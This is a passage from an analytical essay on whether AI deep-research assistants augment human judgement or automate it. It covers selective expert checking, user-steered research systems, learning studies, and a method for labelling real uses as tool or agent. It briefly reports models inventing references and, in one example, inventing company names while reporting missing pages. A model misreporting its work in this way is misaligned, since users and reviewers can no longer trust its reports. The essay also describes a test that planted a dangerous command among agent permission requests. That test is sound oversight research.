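Experts may not need to check every claim, because they can skip those they know to be true and focus on those that look odd or matter most to the decision. Suppose an expert reviewing the 80-claim report can pick out ten claims that are three times as likely as average to be wrong. Half an hour spent checking those ten would turn up three of the eight wrong claims on average, instead of the one expected from checking ten at random. If the expert also checks every claim that the decision depends on, the remaining errors may do little harm.

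Some evidence suggests that errors cluster in places an expert could learn to check. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* tested tools on cardiology topics and found that none invented a reference when asked for up to ten. When asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, or 17%. All ten came after the eleventh reference, and nine were on a single broad, emerging topic. Rao and colleagues found that 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links failed on healthcare questions, compared with 4% on mathematics questions.

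Experts also notice errors that other readers don't. According to Wong and colleagues, specialists who reviewed an AI-written article on their own field found made-up trials and wrong statements about regulatory approvals that would have looked innocuous to anyone else.

But Kelley and colleagues warn that people who check only what looks suspicious may not check a report at all if its only errors are hard to spot. Keplinger and colleagues found a subtle inaccuracy in over half the cited statements from OpenAI's product, which suggests that such errors are common. Wong and colleagues say these errors are difficult to detect unless an expert thoroughly compares the text with its sources, which is the work that selective checking is meant to avoid.

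*A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) tells students to verify every reference that a model generates from memory, but treats a 25% sample as enough for tools that extract information directly from indexed papers. The principle is sensible, but the course doesn't test whether 25% is the right figure. There also appears to be no controlled study of whether experts who selectively check deep research reports do better, or finish sooner, than experts who do the research themselves. It is plausible that experts still benefit when they check selectively, but the evidence so far is mostly indirect or from users' own accounts.

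To check selectively, the translation app's developer would open the sources behind Japan's first-place ranking and see whether each figure measures what the developer requested. That might take half an hour, which is little compared with the cost of launching in the wrong country.

Checking is harder for the analysts who receive due diligence reports every morning. Five reports like the 80-claim example would take 20 hours to check in full, or two and a half hours if the analysts checked ten claims in each. If the firm allows half an hour for all five, the analysts can check ten of the 400 claims. For the other 390, the assistant has done the research instead of the analysts, which is automation even if an analyst signs every report.

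## What changes when the person takes part in the search

An analyst who sees only the finished report has to judge research they didn't watch happen. If they had taken part in the search, they could have corrected the assistant before it built on a mistake, and they might understand the subject better afterwards. If augmentation means making a person more capable, an assistant counts as an augmentation tool only if it does that for the reader, however good its report is.

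"More capable" can mean two things. The translation app's developer might do more with the report in hand, such as explain to an investor why Japan ranks first, or pick another country if Japan goes badly. Or they might judge markets better a year later, without any report. The second is probably too much to ask, since a calculator helps an accountant whether or not it improves their mental arithmetic. But a developer who can't explain the ranking has gained little beyond it.

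Some researchers have built assistants that keep the user involved during a run and asked people to rate them. Others have compared what people learn from an AI's answer with what they learn by searching for themselves. The first group of studies didn't test what users had learned and the second didn't test deep research, so neither shows directly whether people learn more when they steer a run.

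### Steering a run while it happens

*Interaction As Intelligence Part 1* (Ye, Cai et al., 2025) describes a system called Deep Cognition, which displays its searches, its reasoning and a growing draft. The user can pause it at any time, choose among search terms, point it to a website or question a single claim. One participant began by asking about new interfaces that make language models easier to interpret in writing. They then told the system to include a particular PhD dissertation and a research team's work, and ended up asking which fields the scholars in that area had since moved to. Someone who typed a request and left would have had to think of that last question in advance.

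The study had 13 graduate students. Each chose a question they wanted answered, spent up to 30 minutes on it with Deep Cognition, and gave the same question to the deep research products of Google, OpenAI and xAI. They then rated all four from 1 to 5:

| Average rating | Deep Cognition | Gemini | OpenAI | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report: organisation | 4.4 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Report: up-to-date research | 4.5 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
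| Report: coverage | 4.0 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Report: depth | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Report: relevance | 3.8 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Report: helpfulness | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Experience: detailed control | 4.7 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Experience: intervening during the run | 4.7 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Experience: results worth the effort | 4.5 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Experience: inspiration | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 3.2 |

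Participants felt much more in control of Deep Cognition, but they rated its reports slightly below Gemini's on average (4.1 against 4.3). Its lower rating for relevance is odd, because a report that someone has steered ought to fit their question better. Perhaps some participants' interests shifted during the search, so the final report no longer matched their original question. Deep Cognition and Gemini tied on "inspiration", the rating closest to augmentation, which measured whether a system stimulated new ideas.

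Ye and colleagues put more weight on a different comparison. Deep Cognition's reports averaged 4.1 with the participants' involvement and 2.5 without it. However, the researchers had told participants to aim for 4 or 5 points on every dimension before stopping, so the high scores were partly a result of the study's design. Their instructions also described other systems as using "black-box search strategies", which may have influenced the ratings.

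In a second test, Ye and colleagues measured accuracy instead of opinion, using 22 questions from BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese-language test of finding information on the web. Deep Cognition, Gemini and OpenAI's product each answered 9 correctly on their own. Deep Cognition answered 10 correctly with help from people who had middle-school-level knowledge, and 16 with help from graduate students. This suggests that taking part helps mainly when the person knows something useful.

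The evidence is thin, though. Each group had only four people, and if the graduate students' help had made no difference, a gap of seven or more questions between two sets of 22 answers would still occur by chance about 7% of the time. No group of graduate students used an ordinary search engine, either, so the students alone may account for some of the result.

Participants didn't want to be involved in everything. They stepped in to clarify the question, add what they knew and direct the search towards promising pages, but mostly left the reasoning and summarising to the system. One said, "I will assume that AI can find useful information by itself". Leaving that work to the system is a sensible way to save effort, but someone who did so might not have caught the model's misjudgement of the European survey in the translation run.

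### Dividing the steps between person and assistant

Cocoa, a system that Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) built for scientists, lets the user keep that kind of judgement. (Feng also worked on the L1 to L5 scale.) The agent writes a plan inside the user's document, and the user assigns each step to the agent or to themselves. The agent stops when it reaches one of the user's steps. The user can also correct the result of any step, for instance by removing irrelevant papers, and have the agent redo the steps that follow. In the translation run, the developer could have left the smartphone figures to the agent and decided personally how to measure interest in languages.

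Sixteen researchers in computer science and nearby fields tried Cocoa in late 2024. Each used it for one task from their own work and an ordinary chat window for another. Both systems used the same GPT-4o agent, so the comparison isolates the effect of the design better than Deep Cognition's did. The median rating for how easily they could steer the system was 4 out of 5 for Cocoa and 3 for chat, a statistically significant difference. Ratings of ease of use didn't differ significantly, and neither did ratings of how useful and insightful the output was, which had a median of 3.5 for both systems.

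How people spent their time changed more. With chat, they spent 54% of the session looking over the agent's output and 3% asking it to revise that output. With Cocoa, they spent 34% looking over the output and 15% revising results or completing steps themselves. So they were more active, though the study didn't test whether they understood the papers better.

Most participants in the lab gave every step to the agent, including steps that Cocoa had assigned to the user by default. Some were curious about what it could do, and one said they had little time. Seven of the 16 then used Cocoa for a week on real projects and kept more steps for themselves, such as strategic decisions, close reading and developing arguments. One said the structured plan made them think harder about what they were looking for. These seven had agreed to continue after the lab session, so they may have liked Cocoa more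 than the others did.

*InterDeepResearch* shows the run in more detail. One panel gives a running account of the research, a second maps how each step depends on earlier ones, and a third shows the underlying pages. The user can stop the agent, quote something it found and give new instructions. They can also select a sentence and have the system trace it to its evidence.

The system's builders illustrate this with a fictional recruiter looking for Chinese founders in a group of new start-ups. The recruiter sees that the agent is searching haphazardly, stops it and tells it to find a complete list of the companies first. Later the agent reports that pages for many companies are missing. The recruiter checks the list, finds that the agent invented those companies' names, and tells it to follow the list strictly. A reader of the finished report might have caught the invented companies, but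 probably wouldn't have known that a complete list existed.

In the user study, 15 frequent users of deep research products gave the system an average of 4.8 out of 5 for showing its process, 4.4 for flexible steering and 4.5 for satisfaction with the result. They didn't rate any other system for comparison, so we can't tell from the scores whether involvement improved anything. The system's developers also report competitive scores on two benchmarks, but they ran those tests without a user.

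The builders of all three systems ran these studies themselves, and people may rate a system generously when its makers have just shown them how it works. Even so, in neither comparison did people rate the output clearly higher than that of the best alternative they tried, though samples this small could miss a modest improvement.

Carnot, the system from Russo and colleagues, applies a similar idea to a company's own data. It turns a question into a series of steps, waits for the user to criticise the plan, and then lets them run one step at a time. In the builders' example, an analyst asks which complaints about a product are most common. After the first few steps, the analyst notices that the filter for complaints looks only at star ratings and ignores the written reviews. They edit the filter, and Carnot continues without repeating the earlier work. To make that correction, the analyst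 has to understand how complaints appear in the data, and they can use that knowledge again. The example comes from a software demonstration, so it doesn't show how often real analysts would notice such a mistake.

### What people learn from an answer and from a search

Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, two marketing professors, ran the largest experiments on learning. The seven experiments had 10,462 participants in total, according to the abstract in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025). They theorize that gathering and combining sources is part of learning, and that people who are given a summary therefore gain shallower knowledge.

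Hedrih (2026), in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, describes the main experiments. In the first, 1,104 people used either Google or ChatGPT to learn about planting a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for a friend. Because people who used ChatGPT might have seen different information, the second experiment gave all 1,979 participants the same results, either as linked websites or as a summary. A third experiment compared ordinary Google results with Google's AI summaries, using advice about a healthier lifestyle.

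People who read AI summaries spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things. They also put less thought into their advice, spent less time writing it and felt less ownership of it. Their advice was shorter and more alike. In another experiment, 1,501 people read the advice without knowing how its writers had done their research. They rated the advice based on AI summaries as less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025).

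Hedrih reports the direction of these differences but not their size, and with samples this large even a small difference can be statistically significant. The participants also had little at stake, because their pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice. These experiments looked at what people said they had learned and what they wrote, but didn't test their knowledge.

In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) randomly assigned people to learn about nutrition and meal planning with either ChatGPT or Google for at least ten minutes a day over eight days, then tested them. The Google group added a term to each search to turn off Google's AI summaries. The test had nine multiple-choice questions and four open ones. Some questions asked for facts, others asked participants to judge which of two meal plans was healthier, and one asked them to write their own three-day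 plan.

On average, the ChatGPT group did worse, especially on questions that required critical judgement. Daily diaries suggest this was because participants left much of the choice of information to ChatGPT and felt less in control of what they were learning. ChatGPT also tended to provide ready-made solutions instead of the principles behind them. A ranking of countries has the same weakness for a reader who wants to judge a market that isn't on the list.

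An experiment on debated topics found no such difference. In *Search or Chat?* (Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues, 2026), 194 people listed arguments for and against a claim such as "Bottled water should be banned", researched it with either a chatbot or a search engine, and then listed arguments again. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how many new arguments they gave or in how well they reasoned about their own position. The chatbot users spent longer with their tool, which may have made up for some of the effort it saved them.

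This result is compatible with a modest loss of learning, because a study of this size would often miss one. A standard approximation gives the smallest difference that a study with two equal groups will detect 80% of the time:

```
smallest difference ≈ 5.6 / √N    (in standard deviations)

N = total number of participants

N = 194:      0.40
N = 1,104:    0.17
```

A standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary. If the chatbot lowered people's scores by 0.2 standard deviations, Melumad and Yun's first experiment would probably have detected it, but the study of debated topics probably wouldn't have. The topics may also matter, because most people have already heard the arguments about school uniforms and neither tool could teach them much in one sitting. Eight days on nutrition leaves more room to learn.

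### When AI helps people learn

Trials in education are more favourable to AI. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, a review of randomised trials, combined 12 studies, covering 955 students, of personalised learning aids built on language models. The aids raised knowledge scores by an average of 0.53 standard deviations, enough to put a typical student who used one ahead of about 70% of those who didn't. But results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a loss of 0.81 standard deviations to a gain of 1.88, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

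*The calculator analogy* describes four other reviews from 2025 that also found mostly positive effects on learning. In one of them, the gains were strongest in knowledge and skills, and smaller and more fragile in students' autonomy and agency.

These findings don't necessarily conflict with the experiments on search. A learning aid is meant to teach, and can ask questions or adjust to what a student doesn't know, while a deep research assistant is meant to produce a report. Tools that generate learning materials are arguably more like deep research assistants, but the review found only three studies of them, and the results were too imprecise to tell whether the tools helped.

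What people do alongside the AI probably matters as well. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) studied web browsing and found that people who adopt language models go on to visit a wider range of sites and increasingly combine the models with ordinary search. Mittal and colleagues' diaries, by contrast, suggested that chatting narrows what people explore. People in the browsing data chose their own tools, while those in the eight-day experiment were assigned one. The wider browsing shows that an AI's answer can be the start of a search, though it doesn't prove that anyone learned more.

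### How far this applies to deep research

There appears to be no published trial of learning with deep research itself, and it's unclear whether the loss would be larger or smaller than with a chatbot. It could be larger because the assistant takes over more of the work, generating dozens of follow-up questions that a chatbot user would have to think of.

The effect could also be smaller, because a long report may contain evidence that its reader would never have found. Melumad and Yun's second experiment held the facts constant, which is the right way to test their theory, but most users aren't choosing between two ways of getting the same facts. The developer might learn more about ten countries from half an hour of reading a report than from half an hour of searching, even if four hours of searching would have taught them more than either.

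Links to sources alone probably don't solve the problem. Melumad and Yun found the same differences even when the AI's summaries came with web links, according to Hedrih. A deep research report may have 80 links instead of a few, but the extra links don't help a reader who opens none of them.

A better trial would recruit people who face a real decision and randomly assign them to search for themselves, read a finished report or steer the assistant as it searches. All three groups would get the same amount of time. A week later, without their notes, they would answer questions that the report didn't cover, such as how they would judge a country it left out. If the people who steered did better than those who only read, that would be good evidence that involvement augments the person. The existing user studies can't show this because they measure whether people feel in control, not whether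 they understand the subject.

The trial should also test participants' research skills. Mittal and colleagues note that in earlier studies, knowledge workers and students who had used AI commonly did worse once they lost access to it than people who had never had it. That hardly matters for the developer, who may choose a new market once in five years, but it matters more for a junior analyst, whose firm expects them to be able to recognise a weak source in ten years.

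### When the user only wants the answer

Many users would object that they never asked to become better researchers. Melumad, in *Learning with AI falls short compared to old-fashioned web search*, describes the appeal of a chatbot: "Ask a question, get a polished synthesis and move on". The developer wants to release an app, and reading about language surveys takes time away from building it. Students, too, are turning from their own searches to chatbots, partly because advanced courses demand more time than they have, according to *Can We Delegate Learning to Automation?* (2024).

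In two online experiments by Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), people who searched with a language model finished their tasks faster than people who used traditional search. One of Cocoa's users estimated that summarising 20 papers would take a day by hand and about a minute with the agent. If such a user had to approve each paper, they would be more involved than they wanted, and much of their effort would go into routine choices that teach them nothing.

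Handing a question to a deep research assistant is delegation, which can be a good decision without being augmentation. Someone who pays an accountant to file their taxes saves a weekend and probably gets a more accurate return, but they don't become any better at tax. In the same way, calling a deep research run automation doesn't mean the user should have done the work themselves.

The objection is stronger if the saved time goes into a more important part of the same problem. The developer may understand the market better by spending the afternoon talking to language learners in Japan and comparing their answers with the report than by compiling the table by hand. Automating the table would then augment the developer's decision-making, much as Licklider hoped.

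It is uncertain whether people use the time this way. In Melumad and Yun's experiments, the people who saved time on learning also spent less time on the advice, perhaps because they had no reason to care about an imaginary friend's garden. A developer with their own money at stake has more reason to think. Cocoa's week-long trial also suggests that having a stake matters. Once people were working on their own projects, they let the agent find the papers and more often kept the close reading and the main decisions for themselves.

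## Classifying five real uses step by step

One developer might spend the afternoon that deep research saves talking to language learners, while another launches the app in Japan without opening a single source. Both could have used the same product with the same settings. A method for choosing the label therefore has to cover what people do with the report as well as what the product can do:

1. Decide what the label is for.
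2. Describe the configuration (the product's tools, permissions and settings) and the use (who asks, who reads the report and what happens next).
3. Answer five questions. Who set the goal? How many important decisions does the assistant make between human inputs? What can it change? Does a person check the report? Does a person take part in the search?
4. If all the answers support the same label, use it.
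5. If they conflict, go by the answer that matters most for the purpose in step 1.

| Purpose | Answer to go by |
|---|---|
| Approving access to data and accounts | What the assistant can change or leak |
| Deciding which reports need a reviewer | Whether a person already checks them |
| Training junior analysts | Whether they take part in the search |
| Comparing how independently two designs work | The number of decisions between human inputs |
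| Finding out who should stop a scheduled job | Who set the goal |

Step 2 has to record both the system's configuration and what the reader does, so a product name isn't enough. Anthropic argues that an agent's behaviour depends on four layers of configuration working together: the model, the harness (the software that runs the model), the tools and the environment. A well-trained model can still do damage through a tool that allows too much.

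The five cases below use real products and invented people. An imaginary company has to classify all five for two purposes. A manager wants to know which runs need a named reviewer. The manager calls a run a tool if its user judges the main evidence, and an agent if the result takes effect without anyone judging that evidence. A security team wants to know which runs can change something outside the report.

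| | Checked report | Unread report | Edited plan | Nightly job | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | The analyst, apart from most of the plan | The analyst, apart from most of the plan | The user, including part of the plan | Whoever wrote the instruction, perhaps months ago | The shopper |
| Decisions between human inputs | Dozens | Dozens | Dozens | Dozens or more every night, plus those of the next program | Dozens before the confirmation |
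| What can it change? | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Orders, through the next program | It can place an order |
| Does a person check? | Yes, the key sources | No | Unknown | No | Only the order |
| Does a person take part? | Hardly | Hardly | In the planning | No | Only to confirm |
| Manager's label | Tool | Agent | Tool, if the user checks the report | Agent | Agent |
| Security team's label | Tool | Tool | Tool | Agent | Agent |

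### A report whose reader checks the key sources

An analyst asks ChatGPT's deep research whether a German maker of home batteries is losing customers to its rivals. The analyst accepts the plan, comes back 20 minutes later and opens the sources behind the three figures the answer depends on. OpenAI recommends roughly this in its training material, where it tells users to validate key claims and inspect citations.

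The answers to the five questions conflict. The analyst asked the research question and checked the main evidence, as people do with tools, but the assistant chose the searches and pages alone, as an agent would. The manager should classify the assistant as a tool here because the analyst checked the main evidence, and a second reviewer would mostly repeat that work.

The label covers only the claims the analyst checked. If the analyst takes a fourth figure from the report next month without opening its source, the assistant has done that piece of research in the analyst's place.

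The security team can also call this run a tool. According to OpenAI's current help page, deep research uses the read actions of connected apps but not their write actions, and eligible apps are available to a run automatically if their permissions allow it. An analyst who only wanted a web search may therefore have given the assistant access to the company's shared files, so the team should still check what the run could read.

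### The same report, forwarded unread

Now suppose a colleague gets an identical report and sends it to a client with the words "see attached". The question, searches and permissions are the same as before. The only change is that nobody at the company has read the report.

The manager should treat this run as an agent's work, because the client is about to receive conclusions that no person has judged. OpenAI tells users to re-check citations before sharing a report outside their organisation, but nobody re-checked them in this case.

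One objection to this verdict is that the assistant took no action, since a person sent the email. People often forward newspaper articles unread, and that doesn't make the newspaper an agent. I think the comparison fails because an editor normally approves an article before publication and the newspaper answers for it, while nobody has approved or taken responsibility for the forwarded report. Still, "agent" is a slightly awkward word for something that only wrote a document, and "automation" describes the case more exactly. The manager should name a reviewer whichever word applies.

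The client might also read the report carefully and open its sources. Then a person would have checked it before relying on it, as with the checked report. But the manager can't count on this, since clients usually assume that whoever sent a report has read it.

For the security team, nothing has changed. An assistant that can't edit files doesn't gain the ability because its user is careless.

### A run after the user has edited the plan

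A third employee asks the Gemini app to compare four sites for a warehouse. The draft plan includes the history of each site. The employee removes that, adds flood risk, and starts the search.

Editing a plan is much better evidence of involvement than pressing start, because nobody can edit a plan sensibly without reading at least part of it. People seem to look at plans more critically than at single actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of that coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests for permission to act. The gap may be partly because rejecting a plan can be the simplest way to ask for a change. Programmers may also care more about plans than Gemini's users do.

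But the employee edited the plan before Gemini had read anything about the four sites. The edit will help them notice if the report omits flood risk, but not if a flood map is 20 years old. For the manager's purpose, the edited plan therefore doesn't replace checking the report, and the label depends on what the employee does next. Gemini was a tool if they open the flood maps before recommending a site, but an agent if they just paste its recommendation into an email, even though the edit improved its instructions.

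The edit would count for more if the company wanted to compare how autonomous two designs are.

The security team should classify the run as tool use, but also ask whether the employee gave Gemini access to their Gmail or Drive, because that access would add a risk of leaks.

### A nightly job that feeds another program

The company also runs Deep Research Max every night. The agent reads the company's records on its suppliers, searches for news about them and writes a report on each one. A second program reads the reports and pauses orders from any supplier that seems likely to go bankrupt.

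Haas and Tadepalli recommend Max for this kind of background work. Someone at the company wrote the instruction, but nobody takes part in the search, checks the reports or approves the pauses. This is the clearest of the five cases, and the manager should call it an agent.

The security team's case is harder to classify. Max itself might only read data. According to Google's documentation, a developer can list which tools on a connected server Max may call, so the company could allow one that looks up supplier records and leave out the one that edits them. On its own, Max would then count as a tool. But the two programs together can stop a supplier's income overnight, and the team has to approve the combination. It should therefore classify the whole pipeline as an agent and record that the second program has the write access, so that people know to switch that program off first if something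 goes wrong.

This use is also riskier than it looks because Google's product doesn't support structured output, meaning data in fixed fields that another program can read directly. The second program has to extract what it needs from prose, probably with the help of another model. Suppose Max writes, "One trade newspaper reports that the supplier has missed a payment, but we could not confirm this." A program that looks for missed payments might overlook the second half of that sentence, which a person would notice.

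Having a person check the results at the end would catch only some of the errors. If the second program showed a buyer only the suppliers it flagged as risky, the buyer could correct false alarms, but nobody would see the suppliers that Max had wrongly rated as safe.

### Research that ends in a purchase

A shopper asks ChatGPT agent to find a quiet dishwasher for under $700 and order it. The agent compares models, shows the shopper the name and price of one, and orders it after the shopper approves.

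This exact case can't be repeated today. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* lists the product as no longer available and directs users to ChatGPT Work. At launch, OpenAI had trained ChatGPT agent to refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transfers. A shopper can try the same request on ChatGPT Work, which has its own browser on a remote computer. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a similar confirmation before payments and bookings, although some sites block the browser or leave the last step to the user.

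The security team should call both products agents, because they can spend money. The newer product also stays signed in to a website between tasks until the session expires, so a later task may start with access the shopper granted for an earlier one.

The manager's verdict is less certain, because the shopper did say yes. If the shopper had opened the noise tests before agreeing, the research would have been augmentation, and ChatGPT agent would only have recommended a dishwasher and then automatically carried out the shopper's decision. The manager would call it a tool, while the security team would still call it an agent. These verdicts would be compatible, because the manager cares about who judged the evidence and the security team cares about what the software could do.

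In the case described, though, the shopper saw only a name and a price. They could tell that the dishwasher cost less than $700 but not whether it was quiet. They approved the order without checking the research, so the manager should call this an agent too.

### Whether the label belongs to the product or the use

The checked report and the unread report came from the same product, with the same request, settings and text. Labeling the product an "augmentation tool" would be wrong for the unread report, and labeling it an "autonomous agent" would be wrong for the checked one. Better research into the product couldn't fix this, because only the readers behaved differently.

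Anthropic reached a similar view from usage data. In its study of agents in practice, it calls autonomy "an emergent characteristic of a deployment", which depends on the model's behaviour, the user's oversight and the product's design. It concludes that tests before release can't fully show how an agent will behave in use. It also acknowledges that an agent that seems to work alone through its API may have a person reviewing the results where Anthropic can't see. Even the company that runs the model may therefore be unable to tell whether anyone has checked a report.

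Whether an assistant augments a person's judgement depends on the person, but not every label depends on how the assistant is used. The security team was right to give the checked and unread reports the same label, because the permissions were the same. Whether an assistant can place an order depends on its configuration, which someone can check before anyone uses it.

### A default for people who must decide in advance

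Regulators and funders can fairly object that they have to decide before they can see which users open the links. A regulator has to rule on whether a company may sell a product before anyone has read one of its reports, and a funder that wants to support augmentation has to choose between proposals for products that don't exist yet.

They can also point out that the design does determine much of the answer. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as something developers choose, which is why they think a third party could certify it in advance. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes an assessment that takes even less work, scoring the code that runs an agent without running the agent. Inspecting the code could show that a plan step is optional or that an agent can call a payment tool. Staufer and colleagues have documented 30 products individually, and their index is useful to buyers.

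None of this reveals whether people check the reports, so anyone who decides in advance has to assume something about that. A reasonable default has three parts:

- Assume the widest access and the most independent settings that a customer can turn on.
- Assume that nobody checks the report.
- Relax either assumption if the developer removes the option or the customer shows that a check takes place.

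Under this default, ChatGPT's deep research would count as read-only research that nobody has reviewed. Deep Research Max would count as an agent until the customer limits it to read-only tools, because customers can also connect it to tools that change things. ChatGPT Work would count as an agent even with a careful user, because it would still be able to act.

Assuming that nobody checks may seem harsh. Whether it is too harsh depends on the cost of being wrong. Suppose that a regulator requires a named reviewer to check each report used for a certain kind of decision:

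```
average gain per report = (1 − s) × B − c

s = share of reports that someone would have checked anyway
B = average loss that a check prevents in a report
    nobody would otherwise have checked
c = cost of the required check
```

The rule is worth having if B is greater than c / (1 − s). In Kelley and colleagues' survey of AI users, 75% said they checked output at least sometimes and 13% said they always did. If those answers are honest and everyone uses AI equally often, s is between 13% and 75%. If half an hour of checking costs $50, the required check pays for itself when it prevents an average loss of more than $57 if s is 13%, or more than $200 if s is 75%.

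| Share checked anyway | Loss a $50 check must prevent |
|---|---|
| 13% | $57 |
| 50% | $100 |
| 75% | $200 |

If people overstate how often they check, the answer moves towards the top row. Even $200 is little compared with the cost of entering the wrong country or rejecting the right job applicant, but it is a lot for someone choosing a commuter bike. So a regulator could assume nobody checks and still require a reviewer only for high-stakes decisions. The EU AI Act already works partly this way, since its heavier duties depend on the intended use.

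A default like this could backfire if it gave developers no credit for helping people check, because a company that spent a year making its citations easier to follow would get the same label as one that hid them. The third part of the default is meant to prevent that, but it only works if someone accepts evidence from real use. For example, a customer could use its logs to show that reviewers open the main sources and send some reports back.

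Anthropic warns against requiring people to approve every action an agent takes. It expects such rules to create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and would rather focus on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in lighter rules. But the default above requires one careful check of a finished report rather than 80 approvals of single searches, so it doesn't conflict with this advice.

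A funder can also pay in stages, which is harder for a regulator. It could give the first half of a grant based on the design, and the second half once a trial shows that people who use the product check its claims or understand the subject better.

### Common mistakes

Companies' descriptions of their products change faster than the products do, and often promise both independence and user control. At launch in February 2025, OpenAI said deep research could work "independently". In June 2026, its help page described the same feature as "keeping you in control", a phrase since dropped from the page. The change partly reflects real improvements, because users could by then edit the plan and interrupt the work, but a user who does neither has no more control than before. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), which introduced ChatGPT Work, promises both that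 the agent can complete steps "independently" for hours and that "You remain in control". An assessment that quotes such descriptions without mentioning any permissions or settings relies on the company's word.

Classifying these tools by run time alone produces some odd results. In June 2026, OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT agent, which could fill in forms and edit spreadsheets, still listed 5 to 30 minutes as the usual length of a task, the same range OpenAI gave for deep research at launch. In July 2025, OpenAI had also warned that the original deep research might take longer than the new agent. A company that classified anything over 20 minutes as an agent could therefore have put stricter controls on the product that wrote reports than on the one that could shop online. A policy that sets a limit in minutes but doesn't list what the software can do in that time is a sign of this mistake.

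An approval button can also mislead, because people may press it without looking. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers who were using Claude Code on a practice project. Partway through, the researchers replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

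The testers had no code of their own at risk. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. People probably look harder at a request to spend their own money, which also comes up far less often. Even so, most testers approved the dangerous command early in a session, before they could have got tired of the requests. A company that relies on approvals should find out how often people refuse requests. A very low refusal rate may only mean that most requests are harmless, so the company could also plant a harmful one occasionally, as the researchers did.

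Relying on an old feature list is the easiest mistake to make, because the page often looks current. When ChatGPT Work launched in July 2026, OpenAI's help page described a browser for public websites. Since 25 August the browser has also been able to sign in to users' accounts, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*. A security team that approved the browser in July and didn't check again would have ended up with account access it had never approved. The help page for ChatGPT agent opens by saying that the product is gone, but a few paragraphs later it still describes agent mode as "currently available" on paid plans.

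An assessment with this problem typically names a product but gives no date or settings. Recording both in step 2, and repeating that step whenever the maker updates the product, fixes this.
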